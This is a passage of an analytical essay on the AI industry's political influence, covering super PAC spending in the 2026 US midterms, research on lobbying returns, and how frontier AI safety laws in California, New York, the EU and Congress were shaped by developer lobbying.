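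Unity among companies probably also matters. Gilens and Page found that the average business organisation had about as much influence as the average mass-membership one. Business groups had more influence overall because about twice as many of them took part in a typical dispute, and they seldom opposed each other. This fits the theoretical prediction that frontier developers are strongest against a rule that would cost all of them money.

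The data are least informative about how regulators write technical rules, because Gilens recorded whether the government adopted a policy, not how well the details worked or whether anyone enforced it. If Congress passed a popular law requiring safety tests and companies then persuaded the regulator to accept tests that every model passes, the law would still count as a success for the public under his method.

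## Election spending and the 2026 US midterms

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is about 0.006% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the candidates AI groups backed in close races lost in November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that the pro-AI groups had struggled to turn spending into victories. But political spending can also influence legislators without changing who gets elected.

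### What election money can buy

The most direct use of election money is to change who wins. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly chose when and how heavily the incumbent's television advertisements would run in different parts of the state, and polled voters every day. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon faded. Money spent shortly before polling day can therefore matter, probably most in a primary, where voters can't rely on party labels.

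Political donations may also buy access to legislators. This is hard to test, because legislators may meet donors because they already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a field experiment, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. The members had all given to political campaigns, but the group called them donors only in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices. In its emails to the other 127, it called them constituents.

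About half of the offices agreed to a meeting whichever email they received, but the donors met more senior people. They met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for constituents, and someone senior in 18.8%, compared with 5.5%. The first comparison involves only 8 offices against 3, but a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

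The email did not claim that the donors had given to the legislator who received it. A donor to a few campaigns may therefore gain access to many other legislators, who hope for a donation or want to keep the money from going to an opponent. The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy, because only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

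If donations buy policy, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it supported wins. In a 2020 study, which they summarised for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for this effect in nearly 19,000 elections involving nearly 3,000 firms. They compared firms whose candidates barely won with firms whose candidates barely lost. Since luck largely decides such close races, the two groups of firms should otherwise be similar. Their share prices moved almost identically after the elections. A second test, using betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave a similar result.

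Other researchers have found larger effects. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, compared firms that backed winners and losers in close special elections and estimated a difference of 1.7% to 6.8% of a firm's equity value. *Corporate Political Contributions and Stock Returns* (2008) reports that firms supporting more candidates later had higher returns, but this may be because successful firms support more candidates. The 2020 study is more convincing because it covers far more elections and uses two methods that give similar results.

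Even so, the finding leaves a lot of room for AI companies to profit. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch could rule out only an average gain above 0.3% of a firm's value from one more friendly official. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 0.3% is $4.5 billion, more than 50 times what AI super PACs spent on the House and Senate in 2026. Their method would also miss any influence a company has over both candidates. If both oppose a new rule because they fear the company's spending, its share price won't depend on which of them wins.

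That kind of fear is the hardest effect to study, because donors never have to carry out a threat that works. The evidence for deterrence in AI politics is mostly observers' claims about what the donors intend.

### Fairshake's method

The AI donors had a recent model in Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a very large fund, punished candidates who wanted regulation it opposed, and gave money to actual or potential allies in both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Its most prominent target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed and runs a tracker of crypto and AI election spending, reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake said this was "thanks to our efforts".

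Brown was running in a state that Donald Trump won easily, so he might have lost even without Fairshake's spending. But the claim could help the industry even if it was false, because it gave senators who believed it a reason not to anger crypto companies.

AI groups also ran advertisements that had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, that cost about $372,000 to air. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment, but didn't explicitly refer to AI. Gober won the nomination. We can infer almost nothing from his win about what Texans think of AI regulation, but he now has reason to be grateful to the group that paid for the ad.

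### Two networks with different aims

The larger AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. It favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides, or "preempts", state AI laws. The Next Web (2026) reports that the network backs candidates who support a "responsible national framework" and opposes those who undermine one.

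Its rival, Public First, launched a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

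If Leading the Future's money led Congress to override good state laws without adequately replacing them, that would be weakening capture. Critics of Anthropic could equally suspect it of entry-barrier capture. Neither suspicion is proof, and both networks can argue that they serve the public interest. Leading the Future can argue that fifty different state laws could be wasteful, and the network Anthropic supports can argue that overriding those laws before Congress agrees on a replacement could leave people unprotected.

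AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This is much less than the $180 million that donors gave, partly because Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. The public record may also be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises reporting that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

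### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. Sledge found that the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

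Other counts are higher. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million in support of him from all the groups that favour stricter AI safety rules. Bores lost even though, by either count, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one.

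Micah Lasher, the favourite, won with 39% of the vote. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Judged only by who won, the race was a win for Leading the Future and a loss for Public First, but the result hardly changed the nominee's AI policies.

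The primary does not show that money is useless either. Bores might have won if Leading the Future had not spent against him, or lost by more without Public First's support. He thought the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", which Leading the Future presumably did not want.

### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks became much more cautious. In July, when Leading the Future had $31 million in reserve, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead. But Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and spent about $10 million in total, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

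Headlines about the results often combined AI money with crypto money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner the morning after the vote. The side the two industries backed lost nine of them. The industries spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. But crypto groups spent $64 million in a single race, where they failed to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

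AI groups had spent money in nine of the twelve races. The table uses White's figures for AI money alone, including some from the primaries.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Public First) | Marques lost |
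| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Alliance for a Better Future) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Alliance for a Better Future) | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Leading the Future), $612,000 against her (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost |
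| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (You Can Push Back) | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists, wants stronger regulation, and You Can Push Back also focuses on AI rules. Together, AI groups spent about $7.6 million on losing sides and $2.5 million on winning ones. That is a poor record, but the money spent on losing sides was only about a tenth of the $79 million they spent on House and Senate races. The largest loss was in South Carolina, where Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million.

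### Why a high win rate means little

Fairshake described the November results differently, saying it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (92%). In White's breakdown of nearly all of these races, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

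A super PAC's win rate mostly measures how many easy races it enters. Fairshake won 84 of 92 races by White's breakdown. A super PAC with no influence that backed the same 74 favourites and picked sides at random in the other 18 races would expect to win 83, or 90%.

The same problem affects the primaries. White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. Counting dollars is better than counting races, though it still can't show whether the money changed any result.

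### Did the money fail?

Super PACs spend heavily when an ally is in trouble, so the candidates they help most may be the ones most likely to lose. Without Leading the Future's help, Graham might have lost by more, or the same voters might have turned out and voted the same way, and the results don't show which.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including one in Kansas, where they had last won a Senate race in 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, and the Democratic wave could explain most of those losses. It could also explain Public First's success in Colorado. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but its own network had backed one of the losers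 and spent far more on Bores.

Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, reports that tech insiders did not see the results as a repudiation of big technology companies or data centres. They have a point about the candidate races, since AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites. However, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue.

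The industry's account fits the local votes on data centres much less well. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which carried no party labels. Places where somebody had organised a vote were probably more hostile than average, but Gallup also found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis showing that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

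Those advertisements are also evidence against deterrence, because candidates who feared the AI industry probably would not have run them. But most of this anger concerned land, power and jobs, so it may not protect a legislator who writes a technical rule about testing models. Culpepper expects business to do best on issues like this, which get little public attention.

For such legislators, the Bores race could still be a warning. White said before the primary, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that one junior member of Congress would matter little and that the super PACs were largely sending a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, similarly told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would target them if they pushed regulation without the industry's input, while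 Public First wanted them to know they would have support. A legislator might reasonably worry about $8 million of attacks even if Bores would have lost without them, but might worry less after seeing Bores's allies spend twice as much. Brown's return to the Senate should also make crypto's threat less frightening.

The networks' spending may also have partly cancelled out. By late June, groups favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million and groups favouring stricter safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, according to figures Rogelberg cites. The 2026 results are therefore a poor guide to what a united industry's money could do.

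The spending on safe seats may also have helped the donors. It can't have changed many results, but it went to people who were almost certain to be in Congress next year. If Kalla and Broockman's finding also applies to super PACs, the donors may get meetings with senior officials, including some whose campaigns they never supported. That access would be valuable when Congress drafts AI legislation.

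The new members of Congress take office in January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the election changed how Congress treats AI. Kovacevich expected a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI regulation whatever the super PACs did, so a new AI law would not by itself show that the industry's money had failed. A better test would be whether members the networks supported or attacked change their positions on preemption or developers' duties more than similar members the networks left alone.

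## Lobbying, and what happened to the AI rules developers opposed

A lobbyist can ask a legislator to change a single clause of a bill, which an election campaign can't do. Research on US lobbying suggests that it usually has little effect on whether a bill passes, but that even a small effect can be worth far more than the lobbying costs. AI developers have tried to stop or soften most of the major AI rules of the past three years. Several became weaker, often by losing compulsory audits or limits on releasing a dangerous model. But developers also lost some large fights, including one by 99 votes to 1.

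### What lobbyists supply

Members of Congress have too few staff to study most of the bills they vote on, and lobbyists do some of this work for them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly work with legislators who already agree with them, providing research and draft text that their offices couldn't produce alone. If so, a company can influence policy without changing anyone's mind, by helping its allies get more done.

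Some of this help ends up in bills almost word for word. In 2013, *The New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen rules on derivatives. A bank's lawyers probably understand derivatives better than a committee's staff do. That is a good reason to ask for the lawyers' help, but it also means the staff may miss a loophole.

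Governments similarly depend on AI companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, partly because government pay can't compete, and warns that companies' expertise is entangled with their self-interest. When a developer calls a safety test unworkable, an agency with few engineers will struggle to tell whether that's true or the developer just wants to avoid the test.

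Lobbyists also sell their contacts, and many used to work for the officials they now lobby. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that when a legislator moved to a different committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator tended to switch subjects too. An expert in one subject would have less reason to switch, which suggests that clients pay partly for the connection.

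Lobbyists can also influence which problems politicians consider. In 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, experts named this agenda-setting as a way the AI industry influences US policy, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. Agenda-setting is hard to measure because a rule that nobody proposes leaves no draft to compare with the final law.

### Measuring the effect

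Comparing bills that companies lobbied against with bills they ignored would be misleading. Companies don't spend money fighting bills that have no chance of passing, so the bills they fight may pass more often than the rest even if lobbying makes them less likely to pass.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with issues instead of companies. They drew a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists in Washington were working on, identified the sides in each dispute and followed the issues for four years. Policy didn't change on about 60% of the issues. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, and having senior government officials as allies was a much better predictor of success.

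Baumgartner and colleagues did not conclude that money is irrelevant. Rich and poor groups often fought on the same side, which made it hard for either side to have a large advantage. Existing policy also already reflected powerful groups' past victories, so an industry could do well just by keeping policy as it was.

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang studied the energy industry's lobbying on federal energy legislation in 2007 and 2008. Kang estimated a model in which firms on opposing sides decide how much to spend. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law. The average return on lobbying was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the firms.

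Estimates of the return on tax lobbying can be far higher. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a 2004 law that briefly cut the US tax on profits brought home from abroad. The 93 firms in their study spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved about $62.5 billion in tax, or more than $220 for each dollar spent.

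This figure is right only if Congress would not have passed the tax cut without lobbying. If lobbying raised the chance of the tax cut by only 10 percentage points, the expected return would be $22 per dollar. If it raised the chance by one point, the return would be about $2.20, still a very good investment.

### How a one-point change can pay for itself

A company that wants to stop a costly rule should expect to profit from lobbying if

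Δp × V > C

where Δp is the reduction in the rule's chance of passing, V is what the rule would cost the company and C is the cost of lobbying.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together are spending about $30 million a year on federal lobbying. If a strict safety law would cost them, hypothetically, $3 billion in total, a year of lobbying would break even by reducing the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, say from 30% to 29%. Any larger reduction, or any success on other bills, would bring a profit.

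Nobody could detect a change that small in the legislative record. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 33,000 bills that companies had lobbied against and another 33,000 similar bills that they had not. The current Congress has at least 99 AI bills. Baumgartner's weak correlations and Kang's high returns are therefore compatible, and finding no visible effect in AI policy would be weak evidence that developers are wasting their money.

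### What AI companies spend

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026) puts federal lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Anthropic's spending grew especially fast, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

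Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But these totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026).

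Estimates for AI lobbying alone vary with the method. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which exceeds Bloomberg Law's record, so Oprysko's count is probably broader. It is safer to compare figures only within the same count.

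More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests, according to a Public Citizen count described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some developers favour more oversight, and other industries lobby against AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and that a songwriters' association paid more than Anthropic did. These groups mainly want to protect copyright, so they may do little to help a legislator who wants safety tests.

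In the European Union, companies estimate their own lobbying costs for a public register. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, used the register to count €151 million in annual spending by 733 digital companies and associations, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared about €10 million. These sums cover all digital policy. Neither they nor the US federal figures include lobbying of US state governments, where developers have had some of their most important policy fights.

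### The record, rule by rule

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, compares state and international rules for frontier AI up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law. The table adds what developers wanted.

| Rule | What developers wanted | What changed | Result |
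|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic wanted less enforcement before any harm occurred. | Legislators dropped a new state regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. | The governor vetoed it. |
| California SB 53 (2025) | OpenAI wanted companies that followed EU or federal commitments to count as compliant. Anthropic endorsed the bill. | Legislators added compulsory outside audits, then removed them. | Became law |
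| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Industry groups wanted lighter duties. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final deal. | It lost a ban on releasing unsafe models, compulsory audits and its largest fines, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. | Became law, effective January 2027 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it. Anthropic's chief executive opposed it. | The Senate cut it from a tax and spending bill. | Failed |
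| Executive order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Industry groups wanted a single national framework. | The president acted after Congress had refused to. | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| EU AI Act (2024) and code of practice (2025) | OpenAI wanted lighter duties for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign the code. | The Act did not class these models as inherently high-risk. The code allows exceptions to outside evaluation. | Act in force; most large developers signed the code |
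| FRONTIER Act (2026) | OpenAI wanted a federal law based on state laws. | The sponsors narrowed preemption and strengthened audits. | Not passed |

### California

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from causing critical harms, and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have put duties on auditors and on the data centres that trained models. Anthropic asked for specific amendments and got several of them, which is clear evidence that it influenced the bill. After the changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI and others remained opposed.

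Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for his veto than the industry had given for opposing the bill. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. Taken literally, this was an argument for a broader law. But a year later he signed SB 53, which applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS notes that an earlier version would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but legislators removed that provision. Newsom's stated reason doesn't explain the two decisions well, and industry pressure may explain them better.

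The case still doesn't meet the two-part test for capture, because it isn't clear that the public lost a good law. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely will disagree, and the bill's history can't settle the disagreement.

Legislators added a clause requiring audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but the version they passed in September omitted it. The final law instead requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS says industry opposition made such clauses fragile in California and New York. Illinois approved a frontier AI law with compulsory audits in 2026, so at least one state legislature thought they were practical, although auditors may have had more experience by then.

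### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with wording copied almost exactly from California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors accepted most of her version but got some of their own provisions restored. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough to require a report. Their safety plans must also explain in detail how they will handle risks. Legislators approved the rewrite in early 2026, and the Senate vote was 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

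Hochul said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to the ban on unsafe releases, since a developer might have had to guess what a court would consider unsafe. But it doesn't explain why the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

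There was also a case for copying California, since two similar laws cost less to follow than two different ones. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, praised the rewrite for reducing the "patchwork" of state rules. But harmonising the laws didn't require choosing the weaker version, as the 72-hour deadline shows.

Federal pressure is another possible explanation. Hochul signed the bill eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). A law like California's may have seemed easier to defend, although the order could threaten California's law too.

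Of the state laws, the RAISE Act comes closest to being a case of capture through the weakening of a law. The industry pressed for a weaker text and got one, and the official explanation covers only some of the changes. Whether the result was against the public interest depends mainly on how much the audits and the ban on unsafe releases, both removed from the text, would have achieved.

The amended RAISE Act is a poor example of entry-barrier capture. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold for the strictest duties. This exempts heavily funded start-ups with little revenue, as well as some Chinese developers. An established company trying to burden its competitors would have wanted those duties to apply to them.

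### Washington's attempts to override the states

The AI industry argues for a single national rulebook on the grounds that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). In 2025, Congress came close to blocking state rules without replacing them with national ones. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *The New York Times* that the moratorium was too blunt.

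The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. It was less unpopular among senators than that margin suggests. A compromise that would have shortened it to five years had collapsed the day before, and once the measure was clearly lost, even its main supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, several of the richest companies in the world wanted this provision and didn't get it, so the moratorium itself can't count as capture.

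Supporters of a block on state AI laws tried to pass it in a defence bill that autumn and failed again. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the proposal "controversial" and said both sides were dug in. It also describes well-funded opposition from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports state AI laws and is funded by donors concerned about safety. Becker's theory of competing pressure groups fits this episode fairly well, but only because wealthy donors paid to organise people who would otherwise have had little reason to campaign.

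In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and states kept passing them. New York signed its AI law a week later, and Illinois approved its own in 2026. The order may still have deterred other states from trying.

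The industry wanted something like this order, but Trump may not have needed persuading. His administration had called for removing AI regulation since his return to office, and its July 2025 AI plan already proposed withholding money from states with burdensome rules. Calling the order capture would require evidence that lobbying produced that policy, or at least that without lobbying Trump would have given up after Congress refused.

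### Europe

OpenAI began lobbying on the EU AI Act before it released ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version that the European Parliament approved in 2023 no longer included earlier wording that might have treated such models as inherently high-risk. The change matched OpenAI's position, but CSIS says that negotiators for EU governments were also reluctant from the outset to put duties on frontier developers.

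Much of the public opposition came from companies that use AI. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open letter in which more than 160 executives, from companies including Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus, warned of high compliance costs and said that innovative firms might leave Europe. The warning that firms might leave drew on companies' structural power.

The final Act still requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary code of practice fills in the details and requires outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who led the code's work on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade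 their own homework". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

By the two-part test, Europe's rules were at most partly diluted. Companies probably helped soften the text, but CSIS finds that it still covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Those duties mostly concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, and the proposal left the main duties on frontier models in place. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which gave the Commission a practical reason for the delay.

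### The federal bills of 2026

The politics of AI safety in Washington changed quickly after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, in April 2026. The White House considered requiring a government review before the release of the most capable models, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. Developers had an obvious interest in a voluntary review, but CSIS sees the order as a sign that the administration still preferred deregulation, which would explain the change without any lobbying.

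On 2 June, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the plan's main idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Which state Congress copied would matter more than the principle. If it copied California and overrode everything stricter, the concessions developers had won there would apply nationwide, whereas copying Illinois would require every large developer to undergo audits.

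That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined audits and incident reporting with a three-year ban on state laws regulating AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock considered it the best federal proposal so far but thought the ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

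The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced the frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act in July. The new version overrides fewer state laws and has stronger audit and reporting rules. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A sponsor's press release will naturally leave out the bill's opponents, but Bullock had criticised the draft only weeks earlier. Another supporter, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, still wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

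This is the clearest case of a proposal becoming stricter while developers lobbied heavily, but it has not become law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico published a weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

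The delay benefits companies that oppose a federal law, but the election campaign may also have contributed to it. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Bloomberg Government that in a midterm year there is less appetite for sweeping legislation that could give the other party a victory. The two-part test isn't yet much use for judging bills that Congress has neither passed nor rejected.

### China, caution and a divided industry

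Competition with China is a common argument for lighter rules. Officials may sincerely fear that strict rules would let China overtake the United States, but companies promote the argument too. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" in its 2025 submission to the White House. Competition with China could justify dropping a rule that delays every new model, but lowering the fine for hiding a safety incident would hardly help developers compete with DeepSeek.

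Legislators removed compulsory shutdown, outside audits and bans on unsafe releases, all of which would have limited a developer's freedom to decide for itself that a model was safe. The provisions that survived mostly require a developer to publish its safety plan and report what goes wrong. We would expect this pattern if developers were successfully protecting their control over releases, but cautious legislators might make the same choices on their own, since requiring a report is easier than defining an unsafe model.

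Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think the industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Lobbying has had mixed results since then, perhaps partly because developers disagree with each other. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which passed, and opposed the moratorium, which failed. These two cases are weak evidence, however, and Anthropic may simply have picked the more popular side. Its support for regulation also has limits. CSIS ranks Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law as one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, but adds that a company may prefer flexible rules without wanting to neglect safety.

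## Funded research, expert evidence and public argument

Legislators usually have to rely on experts to tell them whether a safety test works. Wealthy companies and donors fund many of these experts, including academics, think-tank analysts and technical staff in government. This funding can change what officials believe even if no funder asks for anything, so its effect is very hard to measure. Supporters and opponents of AI safety rules accuse each other of using money this way.

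### Changing the debate without changing minds

Suppose that 100 researchers study compulsory audits of AI developers. Half think audits work and half don't, and each researcher writes one report a year. A company then gives ten of the sceptics enough money to write five reports a year each. The sceptics now write 90 reports a year and the supporters 50, so 64% of the reports an official could read are sceptical, even though expert opinion is still evenly split and every author is sincere.

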